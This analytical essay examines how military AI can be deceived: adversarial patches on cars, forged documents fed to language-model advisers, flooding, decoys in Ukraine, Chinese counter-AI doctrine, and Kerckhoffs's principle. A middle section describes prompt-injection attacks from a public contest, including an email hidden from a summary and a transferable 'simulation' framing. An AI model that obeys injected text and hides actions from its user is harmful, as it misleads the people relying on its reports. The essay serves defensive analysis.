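Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how much of an attack's effect survives the transfer from digital images to physical objects. They trained an older version of YOLO, the family of detectors that the TNO researchers poisoned, to find cars in overhead photographs. With full access to the detector, they optimised coloured patterns to lower its objectness score, its confidence that an object is present at a given place. They penalised colours that printers cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between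 neighbouring pixels. They also varied the scale, rotation, brightness and contrast so that the pattern would not depend on one exact view.

One pattern, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, went on the car's roof. Another design surrounded the car with three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. When the researchers pasted these into photographs digitally, the strips cut the objectness score by an average of 85.5 per cent and the roof pattern by 72.6 per cent. The detector's accuracy fell from 56.2 out of 100 to 7.5 with the strips and 6.0 with the roof pattern.

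Random patterns also caused much of this drop, reducing accuracy to 27.3 around the car and 20.0 on the roof. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimisation. This explanation fits the confidence scores, which random patterns cut by only 21 and 29 per cent, better than it fits the accuracy figures, where random patterns alone account for more than half of the loss. Simulated bad weather, without any pattern, lowered accuracy from 56.2 to 34.2.

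The researchers then printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed real cars on a street from about 40 metres up and in a car park from a drone at about 60 metres. The strips, which had cut the detector's confidence most in the digital test, did badly in two tests in the sun, leaving 43 and 75 per cent of its normal confidence. The roof pattern worked better because it stayed in view. At the street it left 20 to 34 per cent, even when the cars were moving. At the car park it left 21 per cent in one test in the shade, but 51 and 75 per cent in two tests in direct sun. Glare might explain those failures, although sunlight made no consistent difference at the street.

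A detector that reports only objects scoring above 0.5 would miss a car whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.2. But these figures are averages, and a detector analysing video has many chances to spot the car. If a pattern hid a car in 90 per cent of frames, and each frame were independent, the car would stay hidden for a full second of video, or 25 frames, only about 7 per cent of the time. Successive frames look much alike, so the true figure would be higher, but a pattern that usually works may still fail to hide a vehicle for long.

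Distance is a bigger obstacle. In a satellite photograph at 30 centimetres per pixel, the roof pattern would shrink to about four pixels by three, too few to carry much detail. An attacker would need a much larger pattern, which a human analyst might notice. The attackers in the experiment also had full knowledge of the detector, which an enemy would probably lack. Woo and Lee cite other work in which patterns survived some cameras much better than others, and an enemy may not know which camera is overhead.

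### Several sensors at once

A printed pattern changes the light that reaches a camera but barely affects a vehicle's heat or radar echo. To fool a radar as well, the attacker has to change how the vehicle reflects radio waves or transmit false echoes. The radar return must also match the camera image, or the mismatch reveals the deception. Arif therefore recommends combining independent kinds of sensor so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system.

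Suppose an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently of the others. The chance of fooling all three is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Having three sensors therefore helps an owner who is looking for hidden launchers and investigates whatever any one sensor reports, because the attacker must fool all three to hide a launcher. It doesn't help a warning system that raises the alarm whenever a single sensor reports an attack, because an enemy who wants to cause a false alarm has to fool only one. The chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. Requiring all three to agree would make false alarms rarer but a real attack easier to hide.

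The outcomes may not be independent either. Sensors often share a data link, and one model may combine their readings before anyone sees them separately. An enemy may also attack several sensors at once. According to a review in Insight Turkey, a later book by Edward Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", which would combine faked pictures and intercepts, false radar signals and objects built to trick image classifiers. The book is a work of strategy, so it shows how such a campaign might fit together but doesn't show how often it would succeed.

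### Instructions hidden in documents

Language models are open to a simpler kind of manipulation, because an attacker can write to them in plain words. The US defence department unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees, in December 2025, according to Foreign Affairs. A model that summarises reports for these employees receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the reports themselves as text. Training teaches the model to give some of this text more authority, but no firm barrier separates an instruction from a sentence in a document. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in a message, report or web page so that the model obeys it as if it came from the user.

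*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with leading AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model do something harmful and show no sign of it in its reply to the user.

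In one scenario, a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. A message disguised as marketing contains instructions to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. An attacker could keep a report of enemy mobilisation out of an intelligence digest in the same way, and the reader would have no reason to look for the missing report.

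Contestants made 8,648 successful attempts and succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants didn't run out of attacks that worked. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and an AI adviser that reads thousands of outside documents a day gives an attacker many opportunities to try.

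A real attacker would find this harder than the contestants did, because contestants could see the conversation that led up to the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could revise their text after reading the model's response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks in a single exchange. They did not test attacks that build up over several. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool.

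The contest also provides unusually good evidence on whether attacks that work on one model work on others. The researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, although there were only 44 such attacks. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An enemy with no access to a secret military adviser would therefore be wise to practise on the most resistant model it can buy. Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. Near-identical versions of one text, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

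Developers have released newer models since, which may be more resistant. In the contest, the collected attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Across the 13 models, however, ability, as measured by a hard science test, was only weakly linked to resistance to injection, and the link could have been chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. None of the scenarios was military. The attacks' low success rates against Claude are mildly reassuring about Maven, which has used Claude, but a military system's other software could make an attack easier or harder.

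### False documents and an opponent's resolve

A planted document can mislead an AI adviser without giving it any instructions. If the document is false, even an accurate summary of it will be false. This matters most when leaders want to know an opponent's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight rather than give way. Resolve cannot be photographed, so the evidence for it consists largely of words. Foreign Affairs' *The Fog of AI* (2026) warns that AI could undermine deterrence. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* points out that the less each side knows about the other's capabilities and resolve, the harder it is to encourage restraint.

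Suppose state B has closed a strait and state A is deciding whether to send warships through it. If B backs down, A gains 10 on some scale of value. If B fights, A loses 50. Let *r* be the probability that B would fight. A gains on average from sending the ships only if 10(1 − *r*) is greater than 50*r*, so *r* must be below one in six, or about 17 per cent. A's analysts ask a language-model adviser to read thousands of reports, intercepts and web pages and estimate *r*. The genuine evidence supports an estimate of 60 per cent, so A should not send the ships.

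A third state, C, wants A and B to fight. It forges the minutes of a meeting at which B's ministers agree to back down, and fakes a recording of a general complaining about fuel shortages. It also writes posts by imaginary sailors who expect to be home soon, and gets a website to run a story based on the minutes. Suppose the adviser treats each of the four items as three times as likely to appear if B is bluffing as if B means to fight. A probability of 60 per cent equals odds of 1.5 to 1, and each item divides the odds by three. One item lowers *r* to 33 per cent. Two lower it to 14 per cent, which is enough to send the ships, and all four lower it to less than 2 per cent.

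The adviser wrongly counts four items from one forger as four independent pieces of evidence. If it had identified their common author, it would have given them no more weight than one item, and *r* would have stayed at 33 per cent or higher. A's leaders are less able to notice the error if the summary includes only the fact that several sources agree. Language models do not calculate this formula when they process text, but repetition can have a similar effect. According to *How to Make AI Tell the Truth*, published by the American policy institute CEPA, training leads AI systems to treat frequency as credibility. CEPA also reports that a single Russian network published more than six million coordinated articles in one year.

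A filter for prompt injection would find nothing in C's four items, because none of them contains an instruction. C might still put an instruction in a separate document, telling the adviser to leave out reports that B has called up its reservists. That would remove some of the genuine evidence that could expose the forgeries.

C could also fail. Intelligence services grade their sources, and an anonymous post should count for less than an intercepted order. B's preparations for war are expensive and hard to hide, and B can tell A directly that it will fight. C needs to get its forgeries into the collection that A's adviser reads, without knowing how the adviser will weigh them. Forged papers deceived human analysts long before AI. An AI adviser makes forgery more dangerous mainly because one forger can produce more material, and the adviser can process it and report a conclusion before anyone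 has checked its source.

B might also plant material about itself, exaggerating its resolve to make A give way or hiding it to keep A unprepared. B may also have its own AI adviser, which reads A's warnings. Cronin argues in *Will Artificial Intelligence Lead to War?* that American officials want China and North Korea to regard US security guarantees as "ironclad", but that generative AI could change such perceptions in ways that are hard to anticipate. A state can therefore choose its signals carefully and still be misunderstood because of what someone else has fed to the other side's software.

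The idea that an outsider might provoke a nuclear war between two other states is older than language models. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that new technology gives third parties cheap and fairly easy ways to spread false information during a crisis. Foreign Affairs' *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) raises the same concern about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or pictures made with AI) and compares the danger to the 1983 false alarm in the Soviet early-warning system, which could have set off a devastating counterattack.

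*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Its sources, as quoted in *AI Almost Got Us into a War with China* (Delany, 2026), said that aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely. A special operations analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Nobody had attacked the system. The case shows that one false identification can set an operation in motion before anyone checks it, but not how easily an enemy could cause such a mistake on purpose.

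### Hacking and flooding a system in use

An intruder in the network can interfere with a running system at several points. At the last of the 2017 RAND workshops, participants considered how to defeat an AI that tracks nuclear launchers. Geist and Lohn record that the participants proposed attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI itself.

An attacker on the link between a sensor and the model can replace a picture or delay it until it is useless. The attacker can also change individual pixels, which avoids the problems of printing, sunlight and distance. Woo and Lee's digital results are a better guide to this case than their outdoor ones. Encryption and digital signatures make such changes difficult to make or easy to detect. They cannot help if the sensor itself has received a false signal, because a signature on a radar reading proves which radar sent it but not that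 an aircraft was there.

An intruder can also alter a model's output after the model produces it, without touching the input or the model. The intruder might move a launcher from second to two-hundredth place in a list of targets, or make the screen show yesterday's position under today's date. Testing the model again won't reveal the change, because the model worked correctly. An owner who keeps a protected record of the model's outputs can find the change by comparing the record with the display, if somebody has time to do it.

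Flooding a system requires less access, and sometimes none. Suppose a system can process 1,000 items an hour and normally receives 600. If an enemy adds 900 more an hour, the backlog grows by 500 an hour. After six hours it contains 3,000 items, and a new report has to wait three hours to be processed, which in a crisis may be as bad as losing it.

A faster computer can clear the backlog but doesn't reduce the false alarms. If an enemy hides ten real warning signs among 100,000 meaningless items, and the system flags 90 per cent of the real signs and only 1 per cent of the rest, analysts receive nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If they raise the threshold to get fewer alerts, they may lose some of the nine. Language-model advisers have a related weakness when they search a large collection and read only the documents that seem most relevant. If an adviser reads the top 20, an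 enemy can keep genuine reports out by filling just those 20 places with planted documents.

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova (2026) warns that floods of noisy data could deepen commanders' confusion. She argues that AI's vulnerabilities aren't fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, but that interference has larger consequences once commanders rely on AI to see what is happening and decide what to do. These are informed judgements based on documents, interviews and a workshop, and the study doesn't measure how well any attack works.

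It also points out that as military AI becomes more complex, its owners will find it harder to tell any kind of foreign attack on a running system from an ordinary fault. Suppose A's warning system starts to give strange readings during a crisis with B. If B has attacked it, a strike may soon follow, and A has a reason to put its forces on alert. If the cause is a faulty update, the same alert may convince B that A is about to strike. A may have to decide whether to go on alert before its engineers can find the cause.

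## Decoys, false signatures and staged behaviour

An army can deceive an enemy's AI without tampering with its data, software or network. It can set up inflatable launchers, disguise real ones, transmit fake radio calls or move troops it does not intend to use. The enemy's sensors then accurately record what is in front of them. These methods are simpler than printing patterns optimised against a particular detector. A RAND study of attempts to hide objects from US military AI found that such attacks are hard to design and deploy, and that ordinary techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

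An object's signature is the set of features that sensors use to recognise it, such as its shape, heat, radar echo and radio emissions. A decoy imitates the signature of something more valuable. Staged behaviour adds the movements and routines an observer would expect around the real thing.

Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish deception that leaves an enemy unsure what is true from deception that makes one wrong answer attractive. Ninety dummy launchers scattered among ten real ones can create doubt even if the enemy knows that most are fake. The Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 used the second kind. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines, which played recorded Ukrainian voices to suggest soldiers who weren't there. The attacking robots then came from somewhere else. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls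 a first mission at the Pokrovsk command post in January 2025, which was to make a fake radio call because Russian forces were listening. The listeners in such cases may be people, but software that transcribes and maps radio traffic would also pick up the false call.

### What decoys do to an alert

Suppose state B has 10 real launchers and 90 decoys. State A's recogniser flags 95 per cent of the real launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the decoys. On average it produces 9.5 correct alerts and 4.5 false ones, 14 in all. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged object is real:

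P(real | alert) = P(alert | real) × P(real) / [P(alert | real) × P(real) + P(alert | decoy) × P(decoy)]

= (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

The vertical bar means "given". The recogniser misclassifies only one object in twenty, but almost a third of its alerts are false because decoys outnumber launchers nine to one.

B now builds better decoys, and the recogniser flags 60 per cent of them. It still finds 9.5 real launchers on average, but it also flags 54 decoys, so only 15 per cent of A's roughly 64 alerts are correct. With 20 missiles, each destroying whatever it hits, A could previously have struck all 14 flagged objects and destroyed nine or ten launchers. Now it can strike only 20 of the 64 and would destroy about three launchers.

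B could have achieved the same result with 1,080 of the original decoys, since 5 per cent of 1,080 is also 54. It can therefore choose between many crude decoys and fewer good ones, depending on which costs less. B can also disguise the real launchers, for example as ordinary trucks. If the disguise cuts the recogniser's success rate from 95 to 50 per cent, five launchers never appear on A's list.

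A's analysts may not notice that anything has changed. The recogniser's confidence scores are based on data from before the better decoys existed, so it may still show 90 per cent beside each alert. The analysts would need to know how many decoys B has and how often they fool the recogniser to correct that figure, and B keeps both secret.

### Tyres, stripes and mannequins in Ukraine

Machines now do some of the searching for targets in Ukraine, which gives Russia a reason to deceive them. According to *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets.

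In autumn 2023, satellite photographs of the Engels-2 air base showed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers with tyres laid over their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images. Ukraine had received missiles of this kind earlier in 2023. Some observers instead took the tyres for makeshift armour against drones.

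In the transcript of CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, calls tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that many computer-vision models cannot cope with. The War Zone treats this remark as confirmation, but Moore does not mention Russia in that passage or claim that the tyres saved any aircraft. Moore was concerned about how long it takes to respond. If developers need six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

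Russian trucks with bold zebra stripes appeared in 2026, as Ukraine stepped up its use of AI-assisted drones against supply vehicles. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* compares the stripes to the dazzle camouflage painted on ships in the First World War. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said the paint makes a truck look unlike any image used to train the drone's classifier. He expected each paint scheme to work only briefly, until developers retrained the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles.

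The stripes may also make a truck easier for a person to spot. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. The paint therefore helps mainly when software takes over, for instance in the final dive. Humphreys's explanation makes it plausible that the stripes work, but confirming this would require comparing losses of striped and plain trucks on similar routes.

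It is less clear whether Russia's deception at sea was meant to fool software or people. Its Black Sea Fleet painted the bows and sterns of warships black and put silhouettes of ships on quays. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* links the ships' paint to the Storm Shadow missile, which uses image-matching software to detect a ship's outline. According to Euromaidan Press' *British intel Russia uses deception techniques in Black Sea Fleet* (2024), British intelligence thought that the black paint would make the ships look smaller and that the silhouettes would probably confuse drone operators, but did not expect these measures to reduce losses significantly.

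Careless behaviour can expose a decoy. Russia painted silhouettes of fighter aircraft at its air bases, but its helicopters regularly landed on them. Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes* reports that British intelligence noticed and could then work out how many real aircraft were there. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, was referring to this problem when he asked, "How do you mimic pattern of life?" Real aircraft have crews, fuel trucks and maintenance schedules, and sensor data collected over a long enough period will show if a supposed aircraft has none.

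*Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Russian forces put mannequins in trenches so that drones would waste ammunition. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy launchers left in plain view near well-hidden real ones. An operator who thinks they have found a launcher has less reason to keep searching the same field, and a program that reports the most obvious match could also miss the real one.

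### China's "counter-AI warfare"

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has made such tricks part of a broader plan for attacking an enemy's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes what the PLA calls "counter-AI warfare", which has three targets.

- Data. Chinese forces would feed the enemy junk or corrupted data, and use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of a different one. They might even imitate its engine vibration.
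- Algorithms. They would use specially designed inputs and unexpected manoeuvres to exploit a model's weak points and send it on fruitless searches.
- Computing power. They would attack data centres and communication links with weapons or hacking, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers waste time processing it.

*PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, argued that the most reliable approach is to attack all three at once. A combined attack would make recovery harder. An enemy that suspects decoys will want to check more sensors and run more analysis, but it cannot easily do either while its links are failing and its computers are overloaded.

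Decoys can make an enemy reveal its positions as well as waste ammunition. Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue Force fired at night on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as the Red Force's artillery. Many of the targets were decoy guns or what Red's commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units. By firing, Blue revealed where its own guns were. When it began to move them, the exercise controllers called a halt and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. A false alert at Zhurihe could therefore lose Blue the gun that fired as well as the ammunition, whereas in the example of A's 20 missiles it wastes only one missile.

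The exercise is good evidence that the PLA takes AI-assisted targeting seriously and practises against it, but weak evidence of how Chinese decoys would perform against an American system. The account does not include the number of decoys, the accuracy of Blue's AI or a comparison with a similar exercise without decoys. The controllers decided which guns counted as destroyed. An army also chooses which exercises to publicise, and it may want foreign readers to doubt their own sensors.

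Other evidence suggests that the exercise was not a one-off. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills and made pilots tell them apart. Chinese researchers have also studied how underwater drones could ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. The company JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Fairly sophisticated decoys are therefore now sold commercially, though the advertisement is not evidence that the PLA has bought any.

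### What Chinese military writers say about their own AI

The PLA also worries that enemies could deceive its AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) draws on more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-linked journals, as well as newspaper articles and statements by senior officers.

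A recurring complaint is the lack of realistic data. Underwater sensors have a limited view and there are few datasets to train on, while complex air combat provides too few real examples. Chinese researchers propose collecting more data, standardising measurements, generating synthetic examples and designing models that can learn from small samples. The shortage makes deception easier because a model trained on few real targets is more easily confused by an unfamiliar one.

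Chinese writers also worry about the officers who will use these systems. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle the unexpected. Such an officer might welcome an AI's advice but be less able to notice when an enemy has misled it. Some authors warn of "information cocoons", in which users stop considering explanations that the AI does not offer. Others fear that AI will make errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them.

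The articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed discuss hidden backdoors, malicious code, and attacks on computing centres and the power plants that supply them. They also discuss fake signals, maps and videos that an enemy might use to mislead Chinese commanders. One article concludes that AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already collected Chinese experts' accounts of their difficulties with military AI from 59 articles published between 2020 and 2022.

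These writings show what Chinese specialists consider important, but they are a poor guide to what Chinese units can do. Wang and colleagues warn that academic discussion may not match practice, and that official media promote the Communist Party's message and may leave out embarrassing weaknesses. They found reports of AI in use for logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of faster combat decisions or cooperation among several AI systems. Researchers may also emphasise problems they hope to get money to solve. The specialists paid little attention in their writing to the risk that military AI could cause escalation. They may have overlooked it, or the PLA may discuss it in private.

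### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study, has since argued that AI helps those who hide more than those who search. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) makes this argument, and Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) develops it at greater length. It counters a belief common among American officers in the 1990s. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That period has now passed, and armies in Ukraine still hide vehicles from each other.

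Geist's argument starts from the premise that a state knows more about its own launchers than an enemy searching for them does. The state can photograph, measure and track them as often as it likes, and use the data to build an accurate computer model of how they look to different sensors. It can then test thousands of combinations of decoys, disguises, radio signals and real movements against a simulated enemy. Geist's "fog-of-war machines" would plan deception in this way. The enemy has to build its tracking system from noisy, incomplete glimpses that the state may have staged.

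Such a machine could confuse the enemy without making it believe a particular lie. Geist and Blumenthal describe an AI-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no identifiable objects. They suggest that an army could arrange real equipment, decoys and fake signals into a scene just as baffling to analysts and software. According to the review in Insight Turkey, the book calls a similar idea "engineered multistability", a situation with several reasonable interpretations, none of which the observer can quickly confirm or rule out.

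Software that detects fakes may not solve the problem, because it has to learn from examples known to be real, and the hider can limit the enemy's chances of collecting them. The hider can also add signs of fakery to its own genuine signals, so that a detector either rejects real signals or learns to accept fakes.

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains why Geist does not expect more data to solve the searcher's problem. Some of the data will be wrong, and to decide which to ignore, the searcher needs a theory about the enemy that cannot come entirely from the data. Combining the data is also a hard computing problem. Suppose a satellite, a drone and a radar each detect the same 10 vehicles, and a computer has to decide which three detections belong to each vehicle. There are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to match them (10! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10).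 With 20 vehicles there are about 6 × 10³⁶, and each decoy adds another object to match. Good algorithms do not try every combination, but no known method quickly finds the best match in every case.

Lin admires the book but identifies two limits to this part of its argument. The mathematics concerns the worst case, and real battlefields may usually be much easier. A commander may also need only a good answer, not the best one, and approximate answers often take far less computing. Geist and Blumenthal had anticipated approximations and saw them as another weakness to exploit. Every approximation relies on assumptions, such as how fast a launcher can drive or how far apart vehicles travel, and an enemy that discovers these assumptions can violate them.

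Geist seems to have become more hopeful about the consequences. The 2019 article predicted a "more jittery world", in which states could no longer judge the military balance and would have to stay more alert. The 2023 book ends with a case for "tempered" optimism. As Lonergan (2025) summarises it in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, AI may preserve nuclear deterrence by preventing anyone from seeing the battlefield perfectly. The two conclusions are compatible, since the methods that protect a retaliatory force can also conceal preparations for an attack. Geist also co-wrote the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that the US military use AI for deception, so it is not independent support for his view.

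### Whether better sensors defeat decoys

Other analysts expect the searcher to win. Lin quotes the former American arms-control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, who warned that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of huge amounts of data, could make even mobile missiles and submarines detectable. Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear strategy, expected large gains from using AI to combine data from many kinds of sensor.

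The launcher example shows why they could be right. Suppose B's improved decoys fool A's camera 60 per cent of the time, but A adds a heat sensor that flags 95 per cent of real launchers and only 5 per cent of decoys. If the sensors' errors are independent and A counts only objects that both flag, it gets about nine correct alerts and 2.7 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 15 to 77 per cent, and A misses on average only about half a launcher more than it would with the camera alone.

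Ukraine is trying something similar. Its defence ministry says its drone software tells real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but needs a constant supply of new battlefield data to keep up. The RAND study of attacks on US military AI also found that combining different kinds of sensor reduces the risk.

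B can respond by putting heaters in its decoys. If the heated decoys fool both the camera and the heat sensor, A is back to 54 false alerts. But a decoy with a heater, a metal frame and a motor costs more than an inflatable one, and each new kind of sensor A uses adds to the price of a convincing decoy. At some point B would do better to buy another launcher. More sensors may therefore defeat decoys by making them too expensive, even if engineers could in principle build one that fools every sensor.

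Continuous observation is a greater threat to decoys. A drone that follows a launcher from its garage doesn't have to pick it out from among the decoys later, and a helicopter landing on an aircraft painted on the ground can expose the fake for good. But watching without a break is hard. If A has a 2 per cent chance each hour of losing sight of a vehicle, it has only a 38 per cent chance of still following it after two days. B can also drive a launcher and a decoy into the same tunnel, so that A has to tell them apart again when they come out.

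The hider's advantage in data is also sometimes smaller than Geist's argument implies. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at four air bases. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation “Spider's Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that Ukrainian planners had studied the same types of bombers in Ukrainian museums, and that this material was probably used to train recognition software. No one has publicly confirmed that the drones struck autonomously. The operation still shows that a searcher may have excellent examples of what it is looking for, especially when the enemy uses old, exported or captured equipment.

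The hider knows its own launchers but not the enemy's AI, so it can test a disguise against simulated sensors and still be wrong about the real ones. Geist and Blumenthal quote Bracken's remark that deception is "hard to prove", and the Russian ships are an example, since painting them took some effort and apparently had little effect. When a disguise does work, the searcher can retrain its model, as Humphreys expects with the zebra stripes, and the hider can then change the disguise. The side that adapts faster may therefore gain more than the side with the better AI.

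The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Geist's. Deception works best when the searcher gets only brief glimpses, uses few kinds of sensor and has few reliable examples to learn from. The searcher's purpose also matters. An army that wastes a cheap drone on a mannequin can send another, but a state that hopes to destroy all of an enemy's launchers in one strike must find every one. If the enemy has ten launchers, a recogniser that detects 95 per cent of real launchers will find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time, even if it is never fooled by a decoy.

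## Keeping an AI secure when the enemy knows the algorithm

An army that builds decoys usually has to guess how the enemy's AI works, and it may guess wrong. That uncertainty protects the AI's owner only while the design stays secret. Armies had the same problem with their codes before computers existed, and cryptographers settled on the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a secret key. The rule is hard to apply to AI because a trained model has no obvious key.

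### Kerckhoffs's rule

In January 1883 a French military journal published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. The French army was then using a coded dictionary, a book that turned words and phrases into numbers or groups of letters. Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a better system. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory. It must not need secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Officers must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. The system must also work by telegraph, be portable and be easy to use.

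By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant hiding the dictionaries, tables or machines, not the key. If many officers carry a secret dictionary, the army can lose it in any battle that one of them fights in, even if nobody betrays it. Ciphers were also stolen. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French general Suchet and used it to help retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted a method so sound that the army could teach it openly in its schools and let neighbouring countries copy it.

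Some officers thought a weaker cipher would be enough, since most orders matter for only three or four hours and the army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged town may matter much longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. Keys are easier to replace than designs, but replacing them still takes work. Kerckhoffs considered the freedom to change keys essential, but also a "deceptive advantage" that an army should not count on during a long campaign.

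Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same assumption in 1949. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he supposed that the enemy "knows the system being used". He called this pessimistic and therefore safe, "but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will probably find out eventually. In his theory, a cipher is a set of possible ways to scramble a message, and the enemy knows the set but not which one the key selects. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy then knows as much as the intended reader. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys.

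Geist and Lohn cite Kerckhoffs to support their advice on AI advisers, because they think it is dangerous to assume that an adversary could not obtain the algorithm. They do not discuss what an adviser's key would be. If every copy of an adviser contains the same model and behaves the same way, the adviser resembles Shannon's system with a single key.

### Looking for a key in a trained model

Kerckhoffs's rule says that a system must stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace the secret after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it. Several parts of an AI system might meet these conditions.

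Without a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, an enemy cannot calculate exactly how to fool it. But the weights have to be present wherever the model runs. Suppose a military puts one model in 500 drones, and the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of capturing each drone intact. The chance that it captures at least one, and with it the weights, is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Kerckhoffs objected to army officers carrying code dictionaries for the same reason, since the enemy could learn the code by capturing any one copy.

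Replacing the weights means retraining the model, which is slow and costly if the model is large. It also may not help much. A new cipher key is unrelated to the old one, but a model retrained on the same data tends to have similar weaknesses, and attacks on the old model often work on the new one. An enemy who knows the data and the training method can also train a substitute.

A military can keep its own training photographs secret, but much of its training data shows the enemy's equipment and behaviour, which the enemy knows best. The data is also hard to replace, because there are few pictures of, for example, a rare launcher.

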